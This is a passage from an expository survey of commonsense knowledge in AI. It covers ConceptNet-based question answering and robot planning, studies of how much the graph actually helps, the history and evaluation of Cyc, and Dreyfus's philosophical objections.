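Other groups had more success with stories. Speer reported that the best and fourth-best systems in the 2018 story-understanding task at SemEval, a series of contests for language programs, both used ConceptNet. ConceptNet's developers came second in another task, on recognizing differences between the meanings of words, with a system that combined ConceptNet with WordNet, Wikipedia and Google Books. In November 2018 Jiaao Chen and colleagues used ConceptNet to set a record on the Story Cloze Test, beating GPT, the language model from which COMET was later made.

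This was probably ConceptNet's best showing in open competition. But these systems differed from their rivals in much more than the graph, so the rankings don't show how much ConceptNet contributed.

### A test made out of ConceptNet

Researchers soon had a much larger test of everyday knowledge. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, describe 12,247 multiple-choice questions that online workers wrote from ConceptNet's triples. The procedure had five steps:

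1. A program removed triples with vague relations such as RelatedTo, and those with long or non-English terms. This left 236,208 triples and 22 relations.
2. It grouped triples in threes that shared a term and a relation. One group linked "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" through AtLocation.
3. A worker wrote three questions about the shared term, each with a different one of the three answers.
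4. The worker added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation and one of their own.
5. Two other workers tried to answer each question, and the researchers dropped it if both failed.

One question from the river group asks where a person can stand "on a river to see water falling without getting wet". The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom, and the answer is bridge.

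Looking up "river" in ConceptNet doesn't answer this question, because the graph links it to wrong answers as well. A program that knew only which options were linked to "river" could usually rule out at most the one the worker made up, which would raise its chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four.

The way the questions were written favours systems that use ConceptNet in a less direct way. Every correct answer is a ConceptNet term linked to a term in the question. A system that searches ConceptNet therefore never meets a question whose subject is missing from the graph or phrased differently there, as it would with questions from any other source. A worker who wants "bridge" to be right and "waterfall" wrong may also put other words in the question that the graph links to bridges. Talmor and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling workers to avoid obvious clues,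 such as "open" in a question about a door.

The best system they tried was BERT-large, an early Google language model, which got 55.9 per cent right after further training on the questions. People got 88.9 per cent, but that figure is based on the majority answer of five people on 100 questions, so a single person would probably score lower. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with random ConceptNet terms, BERT-large got 92.3 per cent, so most of the difficulty comes from wrong answers that resemble the right one.

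Numberbatch beat GloVe here only in the simplest system, which picked the option most similar to the question. That system scored 29.1 per cent with Numberbatch and 22.3 with GloVe. But when Talmor and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on top of the embeddings, all three did better with GloVe, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. A network that can learn from the questions apparently gains little from embeddings that already place related words close together.

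### Finding the relevant part of the graph

The next systems searched the graph for each question separately. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, combined ConceptNet with a language model in this way:

1. Match the words of the question and of one answer to terms in the graph. "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" gives "sitting", "watch tv" and "pain", but also "sort", which is no help.
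2. Find the paths of up to three links between each question term and each answer term.
3. Score every path for plausibility by multiplying the scores of its triples, and drop the weakest paths.
4. Adjust the list of numbers for each remaining term according to its neighbours. This can help with words like "close", whose neighbours suggest which meaning applies.
5. Have another network read each path link by link, including the relations. The language model's own summary of the question and answer helps to decide which paths count most.
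6. Turn the result into a score between 0 and 1, repeat for the other answers, and choose the highest.

Step 4 uses a graph neural network, a kind of network in which linked terms exchange information. One round of it looks like this:

*h*ᵢ′ = *σ*(*W*₁ *h*ᵢ + average over neighbours of *W*₂ *h*ⱼ)

Here *h*ᵢ is the current list for term *i*, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of trainable numbers, and *σ* is a simple function applied to each entry. As in retrofitting, each term's new list depends partly on its neighbours' lists, but training on the questions determines how much.

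Adding the graph brought small gains, which nearly vanished with a better language model. The last row below comes from *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). All the figures are for the same 1,241 questions, which Lin and colleagues set aside for testing because the official test answers were secret.

| Language model | Without the graph | With KagNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 45.6% | 46.8% |
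| BERT-base | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| BERT-large | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.7% | 69.0% |

With the graph, BERT-large answered about 16 more questions correctly, and RoBERTa-large about four more. Repeated runs of the same RoBERTa system typically differed by more than that.

QA-GNN, which Yasunaga and colleagues published in 2021, did better. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the system adds the question and answer to the subgraph as an extra point, linked to all the terms they mention. Information can then pass in both directions between the text and the graph as the network runs. QA-GNN also uses the language model to rate how relevant each term is to the question, which should reduce the influence of terms like "sort". With RoBERTa-large it scored 73.4 per cent, 4.7 points more than the language model alone.

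### Corrupting the graph

Lin and colleagues presented the paths as a benefit in themselves, because people could read them to see how the system reached its answer. That assumes the system uses the paths roughly as a person would. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* by training systems with the real ConceptNet, freezing them, and then giving them a corrupted graph.

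They used five methods to corrupt every link. Three changed only the labels, one moved links to different terms, and one deleted all but ten links. The most elaborate used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, to search for new labels that made the triples as implausible as possible while keeping the system's accuracy high. The table gives results for MHGRN, one of the two systems they tested, on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions not derived from ConceptNet.

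| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Labels swapped at random between links | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible label on each link | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Links moved to unrelated terms | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Labels from reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 67.7% |

Raman and colleagues conclude that the graph can change drastically with little or no effect on accuracy. That fits the OpenBookQA column, where the system did nearly as well with ten links as with all of them. The facts in the graph can't have produced the gain there. When the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4 per cent, so most of the gain survived without any graph. Perhaps training alongside the extra network improved the language model, or the no-graph figure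 came from a poor run. In Wang and colleagues' tests, repeated runs of one model without a graph varied by about 2.4 points on this set.

On CommonsenseQA the result is nearly the opposite. All four simple corruptions eliminated the gain, so the system did depend on what was in the graph. It kept about half of the gain when a reinforcement learning program chose the labels, but that program had searched specifically for a corruption that would do little damage. Its success shows that a graph can be nonsense to people and still be useful to the system, but not that the system ignores the graph.

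The readable paths were poor explanations. Three people rated the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on 30 CommonsenseQA questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the paths averaged 0.36 out of 1 for making sense and only 0.08 for relevance to the question. The raters agreed with each other only slightly, but scores that low make it hard to believe that the system was following a sensible argument.

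### Replacing the network with a counter

Wang and colleagues pruned KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, removing parameters the networks could do without. Pruning removed nearly all of the part that reads the initial embeddings of the terms, and accuracy didn't fall. The networks therefore didn't need the information that one point in the subgraph was "bridge" and another "valley". They mainly needed information about the kinds of links, and whether each link joined terms from the question, the answer or elsewhere.

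The researchers then built a much simpler replacement, a counter that gives each link a number between 0 and 1 based only on the relation and the types of the two points it joins. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AtLocation link between a question term and an answer term is worth 0.9 and a RelatedTo link 0.4. An answer with one AtLocation link and two RelatedTo links gets 1.7, while an answer with one RelatedTo link gets 0.4. The real counter adds up the links in two rounds, so a link from a well-connected term counts for more. The system then adds this total to the language model's own score for the answer.

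| System, with RoBERTa-large | Trainable numbers in the graph part | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0 | 68.7% |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0% |
| QA-GNN | 2.8 million | 73.4% |
| Simple counter | 3,000 | 74.5% |

An even cruder version, which only counted how often each kind of link occurred and fed the counts to a small network, scored 74.1 per cent. The counter also worked best when it used only the terms in the question and answer, with no intermediate terms.

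The counter is about as accurate as QA-GNN, since its one-point lead is within the usual variation between runs. It beats the language model alone by 5.8 points, so ConceptNet clearly helped RoBERTa on this test. ConceptNet provided a rough measure of how strongly, and by what kinds of links, an answer is tied to the question. That explains why swapping labels at random did so much damage in the corruption experiment, since a system that has learned how much an AtLocation link should count will go wrong if the label is on the wrong links.

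This is very different from chaining facts together, as in the sunscreen example. Someone could still build a system that reasons over the graph, but CommonsenseQA evidently didn't require such reasoning, so a high score there is no evidence of it. The counter also gained 5.5 points on OpenBookQA, which would be more impressive because those questions don't come from ConceptNet. But given Raman and colleagues' deletion experiment, a similar check would be needed to show that the facts were responsible.

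### Language models without a graph

Meanwhile, language models were improving much faster than the methods for adding a graph. These scores are from the official CommonsenseQA test, except those for BERT-large and humans, which are from a slightly earlier version.

| System | Graph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 2018 | No | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | No | 72.1% |
| ALBERT, several copies combined, 2019 | No | 76.5% |
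| UnifiedQA, 2020 | No | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa with QA-GNN, 2021 | Yes | 76.1% |
| RoBERTa with the simple counter, 2021 | Yes | 76.2% |
| People | – | 88.9% |

In two years the best score without a graph rose by 23 points, while adding ConceptNet raised RoBERTa's score by about four. UnifiedQA was about 30 times the size of the RoBERTa system and had learned from far more text. By that comparison the graph was efficient, giving a small model more than half the improvement that came with a thirtyfold increase in size. But anyone who could run the larger model got a better result without ConceptNet.

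How much a graph could help current models depends on whether they lack the facts in question or fail to use facts they have. The ten-point gap between UnifiedQA and people does not show how large that benefit could be.

### Adding a fact only when it helps

*Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) reports a relevant experiment, although its facts don't come from ConceptNet. The task was textual inference, in which a program reads two statements and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, the first statement describes a woman with a very big grin and the second claims that she has been shot. The words themselves don't conflict, but people know that somebody who has been shot doesn't usually grin.

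The researchers had two language models, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, write one everyday fact for each pair of statements. They then added the fact to the prompt and asked the same model for its answer. The test pairs came from SNLI, which contains short statements about everyday scenes, and ANLI, which pairs longer texts with statements people wrote to mislead language models.

| Model and test | No added fact | Fact always added | Fact added if the judge rated it highly |
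|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Adding a fact every time helped in two of the four cases and hurt in the other two, while adding facts selectively helped in all four, by 3.9 to 8.5 points. However, the selection relied on another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated each fact from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. Its instructions included the correct answer to the question, so it could reject facts that pointed away from that answer. Jayaweera and colleagues describe this as an approximation to an oracle and acknowledge that such ratings aren't normally available in practice. The gains are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

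The errors show why selection matters. Without an added fact, both models called too many pairs neutral, and adding one often corrected this. But it also cut Llama's accuracy on the truly neutral pairs in SNLI from 57 to 32 per cent. In one pair, a woman helps a girl with an experiment, and the second statement says that a mother is helping her child. One of the two models wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, and wrongly concluded that the woman was the girl's mother. The fact is generally true, but the model reasoned backwards from it and treated the result as certain. A fact from ConceptNet would carry the same risk, since its triples don't mark which facts have exceptions.

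### ConceptNet in a robot's plans

The clearest recent gain from ConceptNet itself is in robotics. Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptBot*, built a planner for a robot arm that picks things up and puts them down. It works like this:

1. A vision program identifies the objects on the table.
2. The planner fetches up to 100 links for each object from ConceptNet, using seven relations, including MadeOf, UsedFor and RelatedTo.
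3. It turns each link into an embedding and keeps those whose cosine with a property such as "fragile", "dangerous" or "poisonous" is above 0.75. For the jack bean, a plant, this keeps the link to "toxic", which scores 0.79.
4. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads these links and lists the object's properties.
5. The planner looks up the main words of the user's request in the same way, and the language model turns the request into instructions.
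6. For each step, the planner asks the language model five times which action to take. It multiplies each action's share of the votes by a feasibility score, which is lower for fragile or dangerous objects and for those that barely fit the gripper.

If ConceptNet has too little about an object, the planner searches Wikipedia.

Leanza and colleagues compared their planner with SayCan, an earlier Google system that combines a language model's suggestions with an estimate of which actions the robot can carry out. They ran both systems with the same language model. They also ran their planner without ConceptNet, which is a much better test of the graph.

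| Kind of task | SayCan | ConceptBot without ConceptNet | ConceptBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit requests ("I got the plate dirty!") | 31% | 64% | 87% |
| Avoiding hazards | 15% | 58% | 76% |
| Sorting by material | 20% | 51% | 70% |
| Separating poisonous things | 36% | 56% | 86% |

ConceptBot beat SayCan by 56 points on implicit requests, with 23 of those points coming from ConceptNet and 33 from the rest of the design. For hazards, ConceptNet contributed 18 points of a 61-point lead, and it accounted for more than half of the lead only for poisonous things. These gains from ConceptNet are still much larger than those the question-answering systems got from it.

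The scoring also made SayCan look worse than it was. When several plans would work, the evaluators accepted only the safest and most stable one. For the dirty plate, SayCan put the sponge on the plate, which counted as a failure because the expected plan was to hand the sponge to the user. The tests were small too, with ten implicit requests and eight hazard tasks, each attempted ten times.

The researchers also tried ConceptBot with two larger language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, and scored within about seven points of the original version on every kind of task. They think this suggests that ConceptNet compensates for differences between models. But they don't report testing either model without ConceptNet, so the larger models may have needed it less. The gain of 18 to 30 points was measured only with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that others have long outperformed.

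On SafeAgentBench, an outside test with 600 safe and dangerous tasks, ConceptBot scored 80 per cent and the next-best system 46. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the safe tasks it completes (*s*) and the dangerous ones it refuses (*r*):

score = 2*sr* / (*s* + *r*)

The measure gives a planner zero if it refuses every order or obeys every order, which is a sensible way to score a robot. But the researchers didn't repeat the test without ConceptNet, so it is unclear how much of the 34-point lead came from the graph.

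In the tasks of sorting materials and poisonous things, Leanza and colleagues deliberately chose objects that ConceptNet contains, so that they could measure what the graph adds. A household or garden would also contain objects that the graph lacks or covers badly, and the researchers acknowledge that ConceptNet has gaps in specialized subjects. A gap is especially dangerous when the missing fact is a warning. If ConceptNet has many links for a plant but none to "toxic", the planner may not consult Wikipedia, and whether it puts the plant in the safe bin then depends on what the language model already knows.

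## Cyc: everyday knowledge written in logic

Cyc can express general rules from which a program could derive, for example, a warning that a plant is poisonous. ConceptNet's triples can't, so a robot planner that depends on them needs a separate link to "toxic" for every poisonous plant. Douglas Lenat began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and moved it to a new company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Specialists write Cyc's statements, and an inference engine, a program that applies explicit rules, derives new statements from them. Cyc is therefore a test of whether a more expressive format overcomes the weaknesses of triples.

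### What the language can express

Cyc's language is called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write the rule that people love their children like this:

(∀*x*)(∀*y*) ((is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*))

In words, for every *x* and every *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is the parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.

Variables such as *x* and *y* make distinctions that a triple can't. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" would look the same as triples, but Swedes share one king and have different mothers. Logic shows the difference by the order of "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

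- ∃*x* ∀*y* (Swede(*y*) ⇒ king(*x*, *y*)): there is one person who is king of every Swede.
- ∀*y* (Swede(*y*) ⇒ ∃*x* mother(*x*, *y*)): for every Swede there is somebody who is that Swede's mother.

CycL can also relate three things at once, as in "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and it can record what somebody believes or wants. Cyc's first format resembled a present-day knowledge graph. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains that the developers moved to logic because they kept finding everyday statements that were awkward to express in the old format.

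Almost every statement in Cyc is a default generalization. At first each one had a number for its certainty, but dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and nobody could keep them consistent. The developers replaced most of the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion is less likely than another. When defaults conflict, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc's rules favor the more specific argument, and it concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque. ConceptNet users have to add that preference separately, as the flightless penguin example showed.

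### Contexts that may disagree

Cyc divides its knowledge into microtheories, or contexts. The statements within a microtheory must be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. For example, Cyc can name some Jedi in the context of *Star Wars*, but in the context of the real world it answers that there are none. Other microtheories cover a year, a place, a culture or a particular group's beliefs.

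Contexts also save writing, since statements in the 2023 context don't have to mention the year. A context can inherit from more general ones, as Canadian professional hockey does from hockey and Canadian sport. When a new statement contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can then work out when each is true. This addresses the problem of the cake that is both in the oven and being eaten.

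*Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes a separate research system, Companion, that organizes its knowledge into a hierarchy of contexts, as Cyc does. This lets Companion store two incompatible models of physics and search each one separately, and it reduces how much the system has to search for any one question. But according to the paper, a fact placed too high in the hierarchy spreads to every context below it, including those where it is false.

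The hierarchy is also hard for people to use. In a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version for researchers, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran found that every microtheory was linked directly to the most general one, even when it also belonged under something more specific. Clothing, for instance, was linked both to artifacts, as a special case, and directly to the most general microtheory. Some branches were 50 levels deep. Choosing the right microtheory for a new fact could take a trained specialist several minutes, and an ordinary volunteer would probably not manage it.

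### One inference, step by step

Lenat and Marcus use this example: a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs several everyday rules to answer, and they list six:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Somebody who sees an event knows who did what.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment for a person.
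- Finding out that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes people happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program first puts the situation into logic, including the detail that there was no earlier event in which the girl walked. It then assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus print only the start of the argument, but the rest follows from the rules:

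1. The girl is the person's daughter, and therefore their child, so the person loves her.
2. The person sees her walk, so they know that she has done it.
3. She has never walked before, so this is a significant accomplishment.
4. Somebody the person loves has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption.

Cyc can print such a chain as an explanation, with the source of every rule. The conclusion can still be wrong, because the rules are defaults and some parents cry instead. The example also has a gap, since the rule about first steps concerns people, but neither the six rules nor the description includes the fact that a person's daughter is a person. Cyc presumably stores this elsewhere. Singh's chain about the sick cat had a similar gap, which suggests that even experts at writing down obvious facts leave some out.

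### Eleven hundred ways to reason

The method in the example works on any statement in logic, but it is extremely slow with millions of rules to combine. Cyc's developers therefore separated the system's knowledge from its reasoning methods. People write each statement once in CycL, and the system may also store it in other forms suited to particular kinds of problem. Special-purpose programs, which Cycorp calls heuristic-level modules, use these forms.

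One module answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Following the links from city to state to country and beyond could take dozens of steps, so the module works out all their consequences in advance and finds the answer in a single lookup. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. For each part of a problem, Cyc uses the most efficient module that can make progress, and gives up when it runs out of time. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

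Cyc was supposed to use the general method only as a last resort. Lenat writes in a footnote to the 2023 paper that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

This was sensible engineering, but it has drawbacks. Cyc can fail to find a conclusion that follows from the statements it contains, a trade-off Lenat had already accepted by 1995. It can also need new programming for a new subject. When Cyc is too slow at a task, the team shows its reasoning to human experts, asks how they avoid so many steps, and often writes another module based on the answer. McCarthy hoped that a program could put one statement to many uses. Cyc may be able to reuse a statement, but somebody may have to write a new program before it can do so quickly.

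### Why Lenat thought people had to write it by hand

Lenat's earlier work had convinced him that clever search was not enough. The Automated Mathematician, a program he wrote for his 1976 doctorate, started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers but later stopped producing interesting results. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, later argued for the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs well mainly because of how much it knows about its subject.

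The expert systems of the 1980s contained detailed knowledge of one subject and nothing else. A medical program might diagnose a rusty car with measles if a user reported its reddish spots. In *CYC*, the project's plan from the mid-1980s, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd proposed that a large store of common sense would solve this problem and make it easier to add specialist knowledge.

A program has to have common sense before it can get common sense from text, so the obvious shortcut of having it read would not work. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to see this. Lenat thought learning in general also required prior knowledge, because people learn things close to what they already know.

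Lenat planned to write about a million statements by hand. He expected that from the mid-1990s the system would know enough to collect more by reading and learning. He and Mary Shepherd began in 1984 and, he said, did so "knowing we had little chance of success", but they saw no alternative.

The staff found facts to encode by reading random pieces of text and looking for knowledge the writer assumed the reader had. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would generalize this to "animals have heads", then add that a horse has only one head, that two horses don't share one, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. People rarely write such things down, so this method finds facts that programs searching text miss because of reporting bias.

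Rules also greatly reduce the number of statements Cyc needs. Without them, it would need around 100 million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. Its staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other.

### How large it became

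| Date | Statements | Labour so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 person-years |
| 2001–2002 | About 1.5 million | 600 person-years |
| 2017 | About 24.5 million | About 2,000 person-years |

The 1995 figures come from Lenat himself, and *Natural Language Processing* (2012) repeats the figure of 600 person-years. Cyc had cost about $60 million by 2002. Yuxi Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the eventual totals at $200 million and 30 million rules.

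These numbers allow a rough check on whether the system ever began to teach itself. Staff added about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995, about 1,000 from then until 2002, and about 16,000 from 2002 to 2017. The last rate is only about 1.6 times that of the first decade, when people typed in everything. A program that could read for itself should have added statements much faster. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described a knowledge base that people had written by hand and checked one statement at a time.

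### A chemistry examination

The most careful outside test of Cyc's technology was Project Halo, whose results were published in 2004. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, paid three teams to put 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into logic in four months. The teams came from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise. Vulcan then tested their systems on 100 new questions in the style of the American Advanced Placement exams, which can earn students university credit. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and explanations. The teams translated the questions into logic themselves, so the test didn't measure whether the systems could read.

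All three systems did better than Vulcan expected. Most of their marks for correct answers were above 40 per cent, about equal to a grade of 3 out of 5, where the average student gets 2.82. Cycorp came third overall, slightly behind Ontoprise. It got a little over half of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 70 per cent for each of the others. This was partly because, when Cyc couldn't prove one answer, it tried to rule out the wrong ones and sometimes gave more than one letter, which earned no marks.

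Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of either rival's, and Ontoprise had started from nothing, but the evaluators found no measurable advantage from having a large stock of existing knowledge. One part of the examination went slightly beyond the textbook and occasionally needed common sense. It included a question on why tap water conducts electricity well and pure water doesn't. SRI was clearly ahead on this part, where Cycorp might have been expected to do best.

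The professors also rated Cyc's explanations lowest. They seldom found errors, but some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, with so many trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to follow. After the examination, the teams improved their systems and ran them again. Ontoprise's system took 9 minutes, SRI's 30 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours.

The result is weak evidence about everyday reasoning, because chemistry isn't common sense and Cycorp used only part of the full Cyc. It is much better evidence against Lenat's idea that a broad base of common sense makes specialist knowledge easier to add. Each team spent roughly $10,000 per page, so Cycorp's twenty-year head start apparently saved it no money.

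### Why so little else is known

Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that the field might benefit if Cyc were "systematically described and evaluated" (quoted in *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence*, 2016). If the project had run into difficulties, other researchers could learn from its mistakes. But Cycorp kept most of the system private, and no scores for Cyc have been published on the standard public tests used to evaluate other programs.

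Even Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha, never got to try Cyc. He wanted to use it for word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left after three of her seven fall down a drain. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually said, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus".

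Cycorp released part of the system as OpenCyc. The first version, in 2002, had 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, and the last, in June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about 2.1 million facts. Most of these facts only classify things, and a graph of triples can store that kind of fact too. The rules that set Cyc apart from ConceptNet were mostly missing, so people who judged Cyc by OpenCyc missed what made it different. Cycorp said it withdrew OpenCyc in early 2017 because of this confusion. ResearchCyc, which had more of the knowledge, became unavailable around 2019.

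Cycorp had by then turned to selling Cyc. In 2016 Lenat spoke of its "doneness", meaning that most of the knowledge still to be added was for particular specialties such as finance or cancer medicine. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a new company, Lucid, that was marketing it. One project with the Cleveland Clinic let doctors search for patients to include in studies, with requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a type of heart operation). The system was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient.

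### Lenat's last paper

By 2023 language models could do much of what Lenat had wanted from Cyc, and he and Marcus proposed combining the two. Cyc could check a model's statements and reject false ones. It could also generate millions or billions of true everyday statements as training text, including ones nobody bothers to write, such as "people believe cats can breathe." A language model could in turn translate English into CycL, so that Cyc could finally learn by reading.

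Lenat and Marcus report one test of this translation, in which GPT-3 was asked to put into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day in September 2022. The result looked right at first, but it left out "you", got several names wrong, and had the date touching the blue object. They thought repairing this output might still be easier for Cyc than starting from the English. GPT-3 was already three years old when the paper appeared, and current models write formal languages far better, so translation is probably a smaller obstacle now than the paper suggests.

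Their best evidence for Cyc's side of the partnership comes from a medical project that paired it with statistics rather than a language model. Comparing patients' genes with their illnesses produces correlations, many of them accidental. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one, for example from a mutation, through a protein and a chemical reaction, to early osteoporosis. The chain often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that researchers could check in the patients' records. This is a good use for a program that reasons in explicit steps, but the paper doesn't report how often the predictions were right, and it doesn't test any of the proposed combinations of Cyc and language models.

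The paper is dated 31 July 2023, and Lenat died on 31 August. Marcus writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that the paper grew out of a much longer manuscript that he and Lenat never finished, nearly 40,000 words on what had gone right and wrong with Cyc. That manuscript might have addressed some complaints about secrecy. Marcus names Cyc's closed ownership as its biggest problem for academics.

### Which expectations came true

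| Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1986: finishing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that | The labour reached 2,000 person-years by 2017, but the rules were about a hundred times the lower figure, and Cyc still needed hand entry |
| About 1990: by around 2000, nobody would consider having a computer without Cyc | Cyc never reached ordinary computers |
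| 1995: over the next ten years, Cyc would begin to learn by reading | There is no sign of it in the number of statements per person-year |
| About 2001: the public would help Cyc reach 10 million statements within a year | Cyc passed that number years later, mostly through its own staff |

Retrospective assessments of Cyc disagree. Liu calls it a failure and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls the effort impressive but blames the brittleness of logic, because a question in ordinary language never quite matches Cyc's precise concepts. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that Cyc, like most such research, concentrated on knowledge and neglected other things common sense needs. Marcus places it somewhere between success and failure. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group has used Cyc's representations for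 decades, told Marcus that no other knowledge base can express as wide a range of human thought.

Forbus's point holds up against most of the criticism. The format worked well enough to handle exceptions, contexts and relations among several things, and researchers outside Cycorp adopted parts of it. But the economic argument for Cyc failed, because entering knowledge by hand did not prove to be a temporary expense that led to cheap learning.

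In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked everyday knowledge, and wrote that "the question will be settled empirically". Chaudhri and colleagues think it still hasn't been conclusively settled, though they acknowledge great progress on many of the jobs he had in mind for Cyc, such as translation, correcting grammar and understanding speech. Most of that progress came from neural networks and ordinary knowledge graphs. But the neural networks also needed everyday knowledge, and they picked up a great deal of it from text. Wolfram makes a similar argument, suggesting that language models could now generate many of the statements people typed into Cyc. So Lenat was right that a program needs common sense to understand language, but wrong that people would have to write it down first.

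## Can written-down knowledge support general reasoning?

Cyc's builders assumed that common sense consists of statements, so a large enough collection, with a good enough program to combine them, would give a machine common sense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been disputing this since 1965, almost twenty years before Cyc began, and in the 1980s some AI researchers also raised objections. No program had much common sense then, so the argument relied mostly on examples and philosophy. Language models now provide some evidence, and it supports some of the objections better than others.

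### Common sense as a skill

Dreyfus argues in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that common sense is mostly know-how, meaning skill in dealing with things and people. A waiter who carries a full tray through a crowd is probably using skill rather than consulting facts about trays. Dreyfus thought it hopeless to make all such know-how explicit, along with the interests, feelings and bodily abilities that go with being human.

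In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, suggest that a child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may simply learn to recognize typical cases and respond to them. They argue that when researchers try to write this knowledge down as rules, either people need further common sense to understand the rules or the rules become too complicated to be in a child's mind. The brothers suggest that everyday physics may have no underlying theory to discover.

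They also use an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who denied that a chair has simple parts in any absolute sense. A furniture remover might count four legs and a cushion, while a restorer might count joints, glue and varnish. Anyone who enters a PartOf triple about a chair has therefore chosen a purpose that the triple doesn't record.

Stuart Dreyfus supplied the argument that written rules can't capture a skill. In this account, a chess player improves in five stages:

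1. A beginner follows rules about features that anyone can identify, such as how many pieces each side has.
2. With experience, the player notices features that depend on the position, such as a weakness near the king.
3. A competent player sets a goal and looks for whatever matters to it.
4. A proficient player sees almost at once what the position calls for, such as an attack on the king's side.
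5. A grandmaster also sees the right move immediately.

Hubert Dreyfus sees no reason to think that experts still use the rules they learned as beginners. Edward Feigenbaum had argued that people who learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus replies that, by this logic, people who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

This is a plausible account of people, but a machine can reach the same result another way. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching an enormous number of positions and scoring them on features its designers had chosen, which is closer to the beginner's method than the grandmaster's. Chess is an easy case, though, with a small board and fixed rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that researchers can't build up to everyday life by joining such small worlds together, because each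 one makes sense only to somebody who already understands everyday life.

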